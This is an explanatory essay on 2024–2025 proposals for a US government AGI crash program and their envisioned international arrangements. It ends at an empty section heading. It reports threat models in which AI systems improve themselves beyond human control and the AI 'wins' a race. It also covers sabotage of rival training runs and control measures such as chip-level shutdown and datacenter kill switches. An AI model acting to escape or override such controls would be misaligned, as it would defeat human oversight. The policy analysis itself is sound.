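# How 2024–2025 proposals for a US crash program to build AGI envision later international arrangements

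## What a crash program for AGI is and what could follow it internationally

A crash program for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an urgent, heavily funded, government-directed effort to build AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive work before a rival state does. The idea reached the US Congress through the annual report that the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission sent to lawmakers on 19 November 2024. Congress created the Commission to report on the security implications of trade with China. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI, a reference to the secret wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs.

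In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, joined the Commission in calling for programs on the wartime model. Its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, called them "moonshots". Months before either proposal, on 4 June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (dated in Kannegieter 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). In its fourth part, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls his main claim descriptive, meaning that Washington will step in whether or not anyone thinks it should.

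In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider what could happen after a company, a country or a coalition builds AGI. One possibility is "not much", because competitors catch up and governments take the change in stride. Another is that the first project grows, without anyone having planned it, into a de facto world government. The proposals for a crash program mostly assume stakes closer to the second outcome. They therefore raise the question of whether and how control would later become international if one government built AGI under national control. Some of the proposals discuss this question at length, while others pass over it.

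### The technical terms

The Commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These two descriptions do not quite match, since a system could equal people in every domain without beating the best of them in any. The ambiguity may do little harm in a spending bill, but it matters more in a treaty. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organization Forethought, uses a demanding definition, under which AGI can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. One deadline in his draft treaty runs from the day AGI arrives, so he provides for an expert committee to decide, if necessary, whether it has arrived. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the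 AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI".

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, defines superintelligence, the stage beyond AGI, as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It says AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and design their successors with no people in the loop. In theory, 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace would supply the labor of a million researchers. Even a tenfold speedup would be enough for the paper's argument, since it would fit a decade of progress into a year. If the loop kept accelerating, it would become an "intelligence explosion". Hendrycks and colleagues think that people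 who start a recursion at full speed will, by default, lose control of it.

A government might try anyway to gain what the same authors call a strategic monopoly, in which one state's advantage upsets even the nuclear balance and leaves its rivals subject to its will. They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries in most respects but their nuclear deterrent still works. The difference affects what could follow a crash program, because a rival that keeps its deterrent can still bargain, whereas one facing a strategic monopoly can only accept or refuse the terms it is offered.

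Any agreement would concern compute and model weights. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, in practice very large numbers of specialized chips in datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that find a correlation above 95 percent between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests, and they propose that governments guard AI chips as they guard enriched uranium. Model weights are the numbers that a system acquires in training, and they make up the finished product. Anyone who copies the file has the system without paying to train it, which is why Aschenbrenner treats stealing the weights as equivalent to stealing a superintelligence. An agreement based on chips is easier to check than one based on who holds which model, because inspectors can count chips and satellites can spot a large datacenter, while weights can cross a border unseen.

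### How much control a government could take

The US government could direct a crash program without owning it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study for the security consultancy Gladstone AI, lists the main options: the government could keep the AI companies at arm's length and steer them with money or infrastructure, put them on contract, or nationalize them. The study, based on a year of work and more than 100 interviews, does not choose among these options and focuses instead on the security problems that any version would face.

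In the loosest arrangement, the companies stay private and the government regulates them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) defends a version of this in which investors worldwide, including foreign governments, buy shares in the leading AI company and the US government pledges not to seize it. The Commission's recommendation would involve the government more through contracts. It includes multiyear contracting authority for AI, cloud and datacenter companies and a "DX rating", which gives a program's orders top priority for defense supplies. Aschenbrenner compares the likely relationship to the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, but he expects it to become a joint venture of cloud providers, AI companies and government. The companies would agree to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move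 to a secure site.

A president might be able to largely nationalize AGI development without buying the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept national defense contracts and control the distribution of essential materials. If the government's project took all the necessary chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, which would be close to a ban. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this without the involvement of Congress or the courts. Literal nationalization would go further and put the researchers on the public payroll. Aschenbrenner thinks this is possible but unnecessary. He notes that private firms build components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so even his merged venture would leave more in private hands than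 is normal for a weapon of mass destruction.

The program's domestic form determines what a government can offer other countries. A government that buys services from AI companies would need new legal powers before it could give an ally a vote on when a model is released, or assure a rival that nobody in the country is training a bigger one. A government in command of a single project could do both. But such a project would also shut out foreigners who might otherwise have held a stake from the start. Bostrom calculates that a nationalized US project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people, and 74 percent of its economy, from ownership and influence.

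The choice remains hypothetical. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026 and found no merger of the AI companies, no coordinated coalition of democracies and no use of the Defense Production Act for such a project. Aschenbrenner's deadlines had not yet passed, however.

### Five forms an international arrangement could take

The narrowest arrangement is a pact among allies. Aschenbrenner's model is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. For AI, he would include Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and other democratic allies for their industry. Amodei's "entente" is similar. Max Tegmark, who attacks the idea in *The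 Hopium Wars*, quotes Amodei's description of a coalition of democracies that seeks "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI.

Countries outside such a pact would still want the technology, and some could build or steal it. A nonproliferation regime with benefit-sharing offers them a reason not to. The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner would extend the offer to non-democracies, which would share in the peaceful uses of superintelligence and receive a promise that nobody would use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept restrictions on applications with military uses. Hendrycks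 and colleagues use "nonproliferation" more narrowly, to mean keeping chips, weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small pariah states. The United States and China could both want that even if they agreed on little else.

A Quebec-style pact gives allies a veto over use, at least on paper, and benefit-sharing gives outsiders some of the products. Neither necessarily gives anyone else a role in running the project, as a joint project with shared votes would. MacAskill models such a project on Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 percent of Intelsat's votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. In MacAskill's version, the United States has 52 percent of the votes, enough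 to make everyday decisions alone, but major decisions such as releasing a model require two thirds. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which collects this and related papers, presents sharing only a few decisions as an advantage because Washington is more likely to agree to that.

Rivals unwilling to build AGI together might still agree to limit their separate projects. For example, they could cap the size of training runs or stop when a model shows some dangerous ability, but each would need a way to check on the other. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary halts would work. They argue that armies want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and that without verification each side would suspect the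 other of secret work and carry on. To address this problem, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national AGI project develop verification technology itself, including controls inside the chips, so that its leaders could turn to an agreement if racing proved too dangerous.

The last form requires no agreement. Under what Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tries to dominate AI can expect rivals to disable its project before it succeeds. Their methods range from tampering with a training run to cyberattacks on a datacenter's power or cooling to missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default and provides stability "without lengthy treaty negotiations". They do not expect it to last for decades, however, and want rivals to use the time to build up inspection so that deterrence could gradually develop into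 verified limits.

Most of the proposals combine forms in this way. Aschenbrenner, for example, wants the allied pact for an inner group of countries and benefit-sharing for a wider one.

### The main texts and four questions to put to them

| Date | Text | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2024 | Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Essay series forecasting a US government AGI project |
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Essay on the benefits of powerful AI, with a passage on the entente |
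| 19 November 2024 | US–China Commission, annual report | Recommendations to Congress, the first of them for an AGI program |
| March 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues, *Superintelligence Strategy* | Strategy paper on deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness |
| April 2025 | Harris and Harris, *America's Superintelligence Project* | Gladstone AI's study of how to secure and control a national project |
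| 26 January 2026 | Forethought, *The International AGI Project Series* | Papers on a multilateral project; the Intelsat study dates from 13 March 2025 |

These texts differ in genre as much as in opinion, and a one-paragraph recommendation cannot be faulted for lacking the clauses of a draft treaty. They can still be compared on four questions: who joins, what the parties exchange, who enforces the bargain, and when the handover happens, meaning when authority over frontier AI passes from a national government to an international body or agreement.

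The main question about membership is whether to include China. An allied pact excludes it, verified limits are pointless without it, and MacAskill would let it join his project but not as a founder. Some of what countries would exchange can be delivered before anyone has AGI, namely money, chips, skilled people and a rival's restraint. Other benefits, such as a share in the profits of superintelligence or protection from its military use, can only be promised beforehand, so a country that gives up its own program in return for them must do so before receiving them.

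Enforcement could fall to the strongest member, a voting body, inspectors or, under MAIM, each rival acting for itself. MacAskill would divide the responsibility. He would cut countries that break the rules out of AI-related trade and give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the project's datacenters, in case the United States itself defects.

The timing of the handover is the easiest of the four to leave vague. Hastings-Woodhouse wants officials to plan for the world after AGI from the first day of a national project, if not long before. Under MacAskill's proposed treaty, the founding terms are interim, and members must replace them with definitive ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If the whole negotiation waits until the race is won, a government would have to give up authority when it least needs anyone's consent.

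## The US–China Commission's 2024 recommendation and what it leaves out

The US–China Commission, created in October 2000, advises Congress, which may adopt or ignore its recommendations. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its twelve members. The Commission holds hearings and writes an annual report, but it cannot start a program, award contracts for one or make rules for others.

According to the summary volume of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the commissioners heard 59 witnesses that year and approved the report unanimously. They made 32 recommendations and singled out ten, including the AGI program, as the most important. A unanimous vote across party lines carries some weight in Washington, but it is weak evidence that all twelve members had thought hard about AGI, because they were voting on a whole report that also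 covers batteries, unsafe consumer goods and Hong Kong.

### What the Commission asked Congress to do

The recommendation consists of a short paragraph and two bullet points. Congress would "establish and fund" a program dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission gives no budget, lead agency or deadline, but it is more specific about how the government would buy what the program needs.

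In the first bullet point, the Commission requests multiyear contracting authority and funding to match. Congress usually funds the government one year at a time, which makes it hard for an agency to promise a company five years of business. A company deciding whether to build a multibillion-dollar datacenter would want such a promise.

The second would have Congress direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items in what the Commission calls the AI ecosystem. The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of federal rules, based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, that let the government rate an order DO or DX. A supplier must generally accept a rated order and, where necessary, fill it before unrated ones. DX orders also take priority over DO orders. The supplier must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so the priority reaches even the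 makers of small components.

Suppose a factory can build ten electrical transformers by the summer and has promised all of them to a cloud company. An Air Force base then places a DO order for four, and the AGI program places a DX order for eight. The program gets its eight, the base gets the remaining two on time, and the cloud company waits. The government does not need to own the factory or outbid the cloud company.

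This power has two limits. All DX orders rank equally with one another, so the rating helps less as more buyers hold it. If the whole "ecosystem" qualified, AI projects would move ahead of everyone else but would still have to compete among themselves. The rating also binds only suppliers in the United States. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the third chapter of the Commission's report, notes that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and describes the extraordinary precision of the lithography machines made by ASML, a Dutch company. A US program would therefore need foreign cooperation to build AGI, before any discussion of what to do with it, but the recommendation does not mention this need.

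### What is missing

The recommendation also does not answer any of the four questions about membership, exchange, enforcement and the handover. The only end state in it is "U.S. AGI leadership", which describes a position relative to China and leaves open what the United States would do after reaching it.

The Commission did think about other countries when it wrote some of its other recommendations. Five of the remaining 31 give allies or partners a role in policy toward China or in developing technology:

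| No. | Subject | Role for allies or partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI program | None |
| 6 | Quantum technology | Possible joint development, and a share in the lead |
| 16 | Export controls | Support for US controls, and possible new "international arrangements" |
| 22 | Goals for economic relations with China | Coordinated policies, where appropriate |
| 24 | Cheap Chinese exports | A possible trade defense coalition, on which Congress would hold hearings |
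| 27 | China's military industry | Joint controls on key technologies |

The Commission asks for action on the safety of imported consumer goods, medical devices and shipping, and it wants the commercial space industry to keep safety "as a top priority" while it innovates. It attaches no safety condition to AGI. None of the 32 recommendations proposes negotiating with China about AI.

The most telling comparison is with quantum technology, because the Commission covers it in the same chapter. The Commission proposes that the government develop quantum technology "unilaterally or with key international partners", and wants a supply-chain plan to ensure that the United States leads "along with key allies and partners". One reason to include partners is that quantum computers need powerful refrigeration, and apart from two American manufacturers the suppliers are in Canada, France, Finland,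 the Netherlands and Britain. But AI also depends on foreign suppliers, for Taiwanese chips and Dutch machines, so the supply chain cannot explain why the quantum recommendation mentions partners and the AI recommendation does not.

Even the quantum recommendation falls well short of international governance. It offers partners a place in an industry, and the word "unilaterally" lets the United States proceed without them. The chapter's discussion of export controls comes closer to the bargains in later AGI proposals. In September 2024 the Commerce Department restricted exports of quantum computers and related equipment worldwide, but made a licensing exception for countries that adopt equivalent controls. Those countries get easier access to American technology in return for helping to keep it from others. The Commission describes this arrangement but does not suggest a similar one for AGI.

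Chapter 3 contains a box on AI safety talks with China. The Commission calls Beijing's engagement "surface-level" and stresses China's reluctance to limit military uses of AI. In its review of the year's diplomacy, the Commission adds that China uses the promise of dialogue on narrow subjects to derail American competition policy. These passages suggest why the commissioners put little faith in an agreement, but the commissioners do not ask whether an openly announced American race for AGI would make China more or less willing to accept limits.

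### How good is the evidence that China is racing?

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, defended the recommendation to Reuters by saying that China was "racing towards AGI" and that the United States had to take it extremely seriously. Critics quickly pointed out that the report does not support this claim. The term AGI appears in the recommendation but nowhere in the chapter's long discussion of Chinese AI.

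That discussion does show a large national effort. In 2017 the Chinese government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The Commission cites an estimate that state-led investment in Chinese semiconductors had exceeded $150 billion since 2014. It also reports that China planned to raise its total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025, and that roughly 50 Chinese companies were working on AI models. China's army was also buying AI, though the figures are old and small. Of almost 2,000 contracts it awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared directly related to AI, mostly for autonomous vehicles, surveillance and similar uses.

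A government could do all of this to strengthen its industry and armed forces without trying to build AGI. Some of the evidence even suggests that China lacked the concentration of effort that a crash program requires. In July 2024, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu complained that the country had too many large language models, wasting scarce computing power. A Chinese Manhattan Project would presumably have put that computing power in one place. The Chinese project of this kind that the chapter describes is Project 596, which produced the country's first atomic bomb in 1964.

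Much of the chapter also describes China as behind the United States in AI. More than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told the *New York Times* in early 2024 that Chinese companies trailed American ones by at least a year in generative AI, and the chairman of Alibaba put the gap at two years. The Commission itself doubted that China could catch up on its own in producing advanced AI chips at scale, at least with current technology. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many observers concluded that the gap was smaller than they had thought. A smaller gap shows that China is a stronger competitor, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government has decided to pursue AGI.

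The chapter also has technical mistakes. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes the company OpenAI as "a closed model". Neither mistake directly affects the case for a crash program, but they suggest that few AI specialists checked the text.

The commissioners may have known more than they could publish. They received classified briefings, and the Commission says it puts some of what it learns into a classified annex. Its incomplete list of briefing topics includes Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese surveillance from the air and space, but not AI. A secret Chinese program might also leave few traces in public documents. So China may have been racing even though the public evidence is weak, but the Commission asked Congress for a wartime effort without giving the public a way to check its main premise.

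Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, made a better argument, because it does not depend on what China was doing in 2024. At a hearing on the report, he said that being first to AGI was critical and that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if the Chinese government got there first (Washington Times, 2024). On this view, even a modest chance of a Chinese program could justify an American one, since the disadvantage would be permanent.

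The argument depends on the disadvantage being "perpetual", but Kuiken's quoted remarks don't support that claim. If a rival could catch up in a year or two, second place would be harmful but bearable. If the disadvantage would last forever, China has the same reason to fear an American victory. Hendrycks and colleagues later based their argument about sabotage on that fear. A government that wanted China to stay calm while it raced would need to say what it planned to do with its lead, but the Commission did not suggest a plan.

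### The "suicide race" objection

The day after the Commission published its report, Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, rejected the proposal. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) called an AGI race "a suicide race". He argues that AGI would by definition outdo people at AI research and so would set off rapid, recursive self-improvement, and that nobody yet knows how to control such a system or give it reliable goals. A race would leave no time to find out and would reward each side for handing decisions over to the AI. In his view, the AI would then probably win, whichever country had built it.

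If Tegmark is right, no government would have control of AGI to pass on, so any international agreement would have to come before AGI. His argument depends on self-improvement being fast and on the control problem still being unsolved when it begins, and others dispute both claims. But a substantial chance of each is enough to make the Commission's silence about safety a serious fault.

Tegmark goes too far when he writes that the report commits "scientific fraud" by suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. The recommendation does not mention controllability. It does use the word "acquiring", which treats AGI as something a country can own and use, like a bomb or a submarine. The commissioners should have defended that assumption, but failing to do so is not fraud.

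Tegmark's alternative is for the United States to build "Tool AI", meaning powerful systems for particular purposes in industry, science, education, healthcare and defense. He expects these to reinforce American leadership "for generations to come". He and the Commission disagree about which technology will keep the country ahead, but neither his statement nor the recommendation offers other countries any terms.

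### Was diplomacy simply someone else's job?

The omissions can be read charitably as a result of the Commission's role, which is to advise Congress on economic and security competition with China. The two bullet points cover money and procurement law, which Congress controls, whereas presidents negotiate treaties and the Senate votes on them afterwards. The recommendation was also too short to include a plan for world governance, and leaving one out does not mean opposing it. Someone could support the program as written and still want an allied pact, a deal with China or a joint international project later.

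The Commission could easily have added a recommendation that the administration study what the United States would offer other countries if the AGI program succeeded. It treated diplomacy as part of its job on other subjects. On export controls, it asks Congress to direct the president to name a senior official who would seek bilateral and multilateral support, and to set up a task force that could recommend new international arrangements. On shipping, it tells Congress how the United States should use its vote in the International Maritime Organization. Still, the omission does not show that the commissioners wanted a permanent American monopoly.

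This gap matters more because Congress has the most influence over a program when it first decides whether to fund it. It could then require safety tests, a role for allies in decisions, or a report on plans for an international handover. Once a program exists and a rival seems close behind, any new condition will look like a delay. A founding law that followed the recommendation word for word would include none of these conditions and would leave whoever ran the program to decide later whether to add them.

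### What Washington did with the idea

In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* describes it as a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI and strengthen American leadership in the field. The White House planned to do this by unifying the country's AI infrastructure, as TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative* reported. The order's language resembles the Commission's proposal. According to the text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), America is in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI, and the order likens the effort to the Manhattan Project. The infrastructure might one day be useful to an AGI project, but the mission's stated goal is to give scientists AI tools, not to acquire AGI as the Commission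 proposed.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that told federal agencies to strengthen their cyber defenses with AI and to work with companies on releasing AI securely, according to Pompilio (2026), *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. One section of the order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to act on the secure deployment of frontier models. The three were to set up a voluntary framework for developers, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. They would also design a secret benchmark for the NSA to use in deciding which new models count as frontier models. Companies that joined the framework could ask in advance whether a model they were still building was likely to qualify.

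The framework gives the government a way to learn what private companies have made, which a crash program would also need. But the companies still decide what to build and whether to join. heise online questioned how free that second choice would be, calling the developers "voluntold". Still, informal pressure to take part in testing is far weaker than a contract to build AGI for the state or an order that a supplier is legally required to fill before others.

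Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026. The name suggests a crash program more strongly than anything before it, partly because Trump had been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes it as a task force coordinating the federal effort to keep the United States in the lead. Clayton heads it and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. The story also names as members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. The task force is to consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others.

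Washington was organizing its own response to AI while leaving development to the companies. A group formed to build AGI would probably have different members. A personnel director can help agencies hire engineers, and the Pentagon's technology chief could help place contracts, but the announcement mentions no laboratory, budget or plan to train a model. A week earlier, Trump had hosted AI executives and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which, according to Fortune, the industry would in effect police itself.

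None of these three steps amounts to the program the Commission proposed, and none aims to acquire AGI for the government. Genesis comes closest in scale and language, the June order in its attention to frontier models, and the task force in its name and access to the president. The three steps also leave the US government unable to promise other countries that an American company will stop.

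## More detailed designs for a national program

The Commission's short paragraph left most of the program's design open, and several writers filled in parts of it in 2025. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI worked out how to protect such a project from China. Two former officials argued for a civilian program modelled on the Apollo moon landings, and the research group Epoch AI estimated how much computing power the government could gather. These writers mention other countries mostly as spies, suppliers or rivals.

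### A plan for a lasting lead over China

Harris and Harris start from espionage, judging that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. American intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies spy on them freely, so an advance at a private laboratory could reach the Chinese military before it reaches the Pentagon. They conclude that the United States has no lead until its laboratories are secure. Researchers told them that a single insight could sometimes make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes.

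They also worry about the hardware. Much of the electrical equipment in American datacenters comes from China, and some of it has no other source. TSMC does almost all of its AI chip packaging, which joins processors to memory, in Taiwan. Another Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that supervise a server even while it is switched off. The brothers want to bring as much of this production as possible to the United States, but they expect that to take years, and a project that started sooner would have to use parts that could not be fully trusted.

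Outsiders cannot easily judge these claims, because most of the sources are anonymous and the public version has long redactions. Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the claims about the company "appear outdated", and Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, who thinks Chinese intelligence outmatches the companies' defenses. The publicly known thefts and break-ins show a serious problem, but not that China has penetrated every laboratory. The brothers also credit DeepSeek with three simple techniques that raised its efficiency more than tenfold, and DeepSeek published them. If Chinese engineers can find such methods themselves, guarding American secrets will preserve only part of a lead.

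Harris and Harris think the project's main objective should be to establish and keep a substantial lead over China and every other adversary. They would actively delay Chinese progress toward superintelligence and secure American research before pushing it forward. They want the delay because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control a superintelligence. An offensive counterintelligence team would work with the project from the first day, both to hunt for spies and to disrupt rival AI projects. Harris and Harris admit that this risks escalation, but they think the present course does too.

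They also want the project to develop AI-powered "denial capabilities" to stabilize relations between the great powers, but the description of what these would do is redacted in the public version. A foreign government could learn from it that the United States would act against other countries' AI projects, but not how far it would go. If the United States later offered that government terms, it would do so after years of trying to hold its country back.

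The brothers favor the Department of Energy as the project's owner because of its experience with supercomputers, security and nonproliferation. Most of the specialists they interviewed doubted that the government could run frontier research day to day, so the department would supervise while AI companies did the work. Private investors would keep paying for most of it. Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. The brothers would let investors earn returns from any models that the project could safely sell, while the government paid for security, AI control and oversight. Investors would therefore have a claim on the profits before any foreign government did.

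Even a mixed arrangement could let Washington promise other countries that it would halt a training run. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the report of a forecasting workshop, counts a project as government-led if the government decides whether to start and stop training and acquires the final model. The workshop's eleven participants gave a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent.

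Harris and Harris want the United States to commit to sharing the benefits of superintelligence with its allies, partly to keep them on the American side. They do not specify which benefits, how much or when, and they don't offer allies a vote. They suggest that Washington work with the Dutch, Japanese and German governments against spying and sabotage in the supply chain for chipmaking machines. If other countries have to choose sides, the brothers think credible democratic oversight would attract them to the American project. But they want to limit the information behind major decisions to a small group, which would make that oversight hard for an ally to check.

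They are far more skeptical about China. No national security professional they spoke to took cooperation seriously. They cite Russia's violations of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and China's refusal to discuss its nuclear buildup as reasons for distrust. They would consider only an agreement that did not depend on trust, for example one enforced by tamper-proof monitoring and remote shutdown built into the chips. They want the project to help develop that technology.

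But they say the technology for verifying an agreement is years away, while people inside the laboratories expected AI to automate most software engineering within a year. The race could therefore be over before the technology exists. The brothers hope that AI will speed up work on verification, but it would also speed up the race.

### The case for Apollo

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, reject the wartime model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that AGI will be useful in so many fields that a country will gain more from using it widely than from inventing it first, and that people will use it widely only if they trust it. By their count, nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United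 States in 70 years, yet the public came to distrust it because of its association with weapons and the fear of radiation. They expect a secret military AGI program to cause the same distrust.

They also doubt that the United States would win a Manhattan Project-style race. Such a race would depend on building datacenters and power stations, and China is very good at building on that scale. It planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

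Their alternative is a public, civilian program that would help small businesses adopt AI, pay for its use in education and health care, and fund research that private investors neglect. It would also invest in safety, shared data and energy. The last of its seven aims is "AGI diplomacy" to prevent a dangerous escalation with China. Chessen and Martell think that presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific effort would lower the risk of conflict. That might help a little, but their program also aims at American leadership in defense, and Chinese planners would probably give more weight to that aim than to how the program is presented.

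An open program would make it easier for foreign partners to take part. Their scientists could read its published research and work on much of it without a security clearance, and their companies could copy its methods. But Chessen and Martell hardly mention allies. Their stated goal is AGI that is trustworthy, reflects American values, broadly benefits Americans and strengthens American security. Under their plan, foreigners would have access to some of the results but no say in how the program is run.

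Openness would also leave Washington with less to trade. The paper calls the global spread of modern AI irreversible and predicts that attempts to lock up AGI knowledge will fail. If this is right, a promise of access is a weak reason for another country to give up its own program, because it could get much of the technology anyway. But the paper also predicts that the most expensive models will cost up to $100 billion each by 2027 and proposes protecting them from theft, so partners would still need permission to use the most valuable part of the technology.

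Another suggested model is Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine program. The Washington Examiner op-ed *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* does list partnerships with allies among the government's tasks, but gives no details.

### How large a program could get

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate for Epoch AI what a national effort could achieve by the end of 2027. They assume that the government starts the project, pools private computing power and spends the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They measure chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI processor, and training in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic.

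| | Estimate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per year | $122–244 billion | 0.4 percent of the US economy (Manhattan Project) to 0.8 percent (Apollo) |
| Chips | 27 million H100 equivalents | |
| Power | 7.4 gigawatts | New York City uses 5.7 on average |
| Largest training run | 2 × 10²⁹ operations | About 10,000 times GPT-4's |

The figure for training comes from two calculations. The first assumes that the program spends $244 billion a year for three years, that 80 percent goes on hardware, and that chips deliver 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. If those chips then ran for 100 days at 40 percent of their capacity, using low-precision arithmetic to double their speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second projects Nvidia's sales and the American share of the world's AI computing power, which gives the 27 million chips in the table and about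 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The agreement is reassuring, though both calculations assume that recent trends in chips continue.

The power estimate is more sensitive to its assumptions. Harris and Harris count 1,340 watts for each H100, plus up to 30 percent for cooling and other overhead. At that rate, 27 million actual H100s would need about 47 gigawatts. Berg and Ho arrive at 7.4 gigawatts mainly by assuming 40 percent utilization, which cuts the power they count by more than half. They also assume that chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient every year, which roughly halves what remains. Gas plants already planned for 2027 would supply 8.8 gigawatts, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to prioritize the project's orders. But in December 2024, Department of Energy officials told the Harris brothers that nobody could bring more than one gigawatt to a single site within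 a couple of years. The brothers thought three to five gigawatts was possible with gas turbines.

Berg and Ho deal mainly with physical limits and assume that the project has money and political support. They warn that a war over Taiwan could both prompt a national project and cut off its supply of chips. Engineers also need time for trial runs before each big increase in scale, however much money they have.

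By August 2026, some analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest more than a trillion dollars a year by 2027, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). That is over four times Berg and Ho's upper figure, although it covers more than AI training. A government program on the scale of Apollo would now contribute less through its funding than through its authority to pool computing hardware that companies have already bought. Berg and Ho calculated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. Pooling would also be the only way to come near their 2027 date, since their estimate assumes three years of spending and no such program had begun by December 2026.

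### Why the program could not stay hidden

Everyone Harris and Harris asked in the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy and industry agreed that the United States could not hide the project's energy use. A single site that drew more power than New York City would need new power plants and transmission lines, and builders would have to order transformers and generators from a small number of manufacturers, many of them in China. Permits and public records would provide more clues. Intelligence specialists told the brothers that spreading the work over several states would leave the cables between sites too exposed. The brothers therefore expect China to know about the project from the start.

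The government could still hide what the computers were doing. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how far uranium has been enriched, but permitted and forbidden computations leave no physical traces to distinguish them. A rival could estimate the size of the American project without knowing what it was training, how close it was to AGI or whether it had paused, so secrecy would make the project harder to trust.

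A rival's secrecy could mislead Washington in the same way. Some Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate office to assess Chinese progress, because the people building AGI would have a motive to overstate it.

### Choices that would ease or hinder foreign participation

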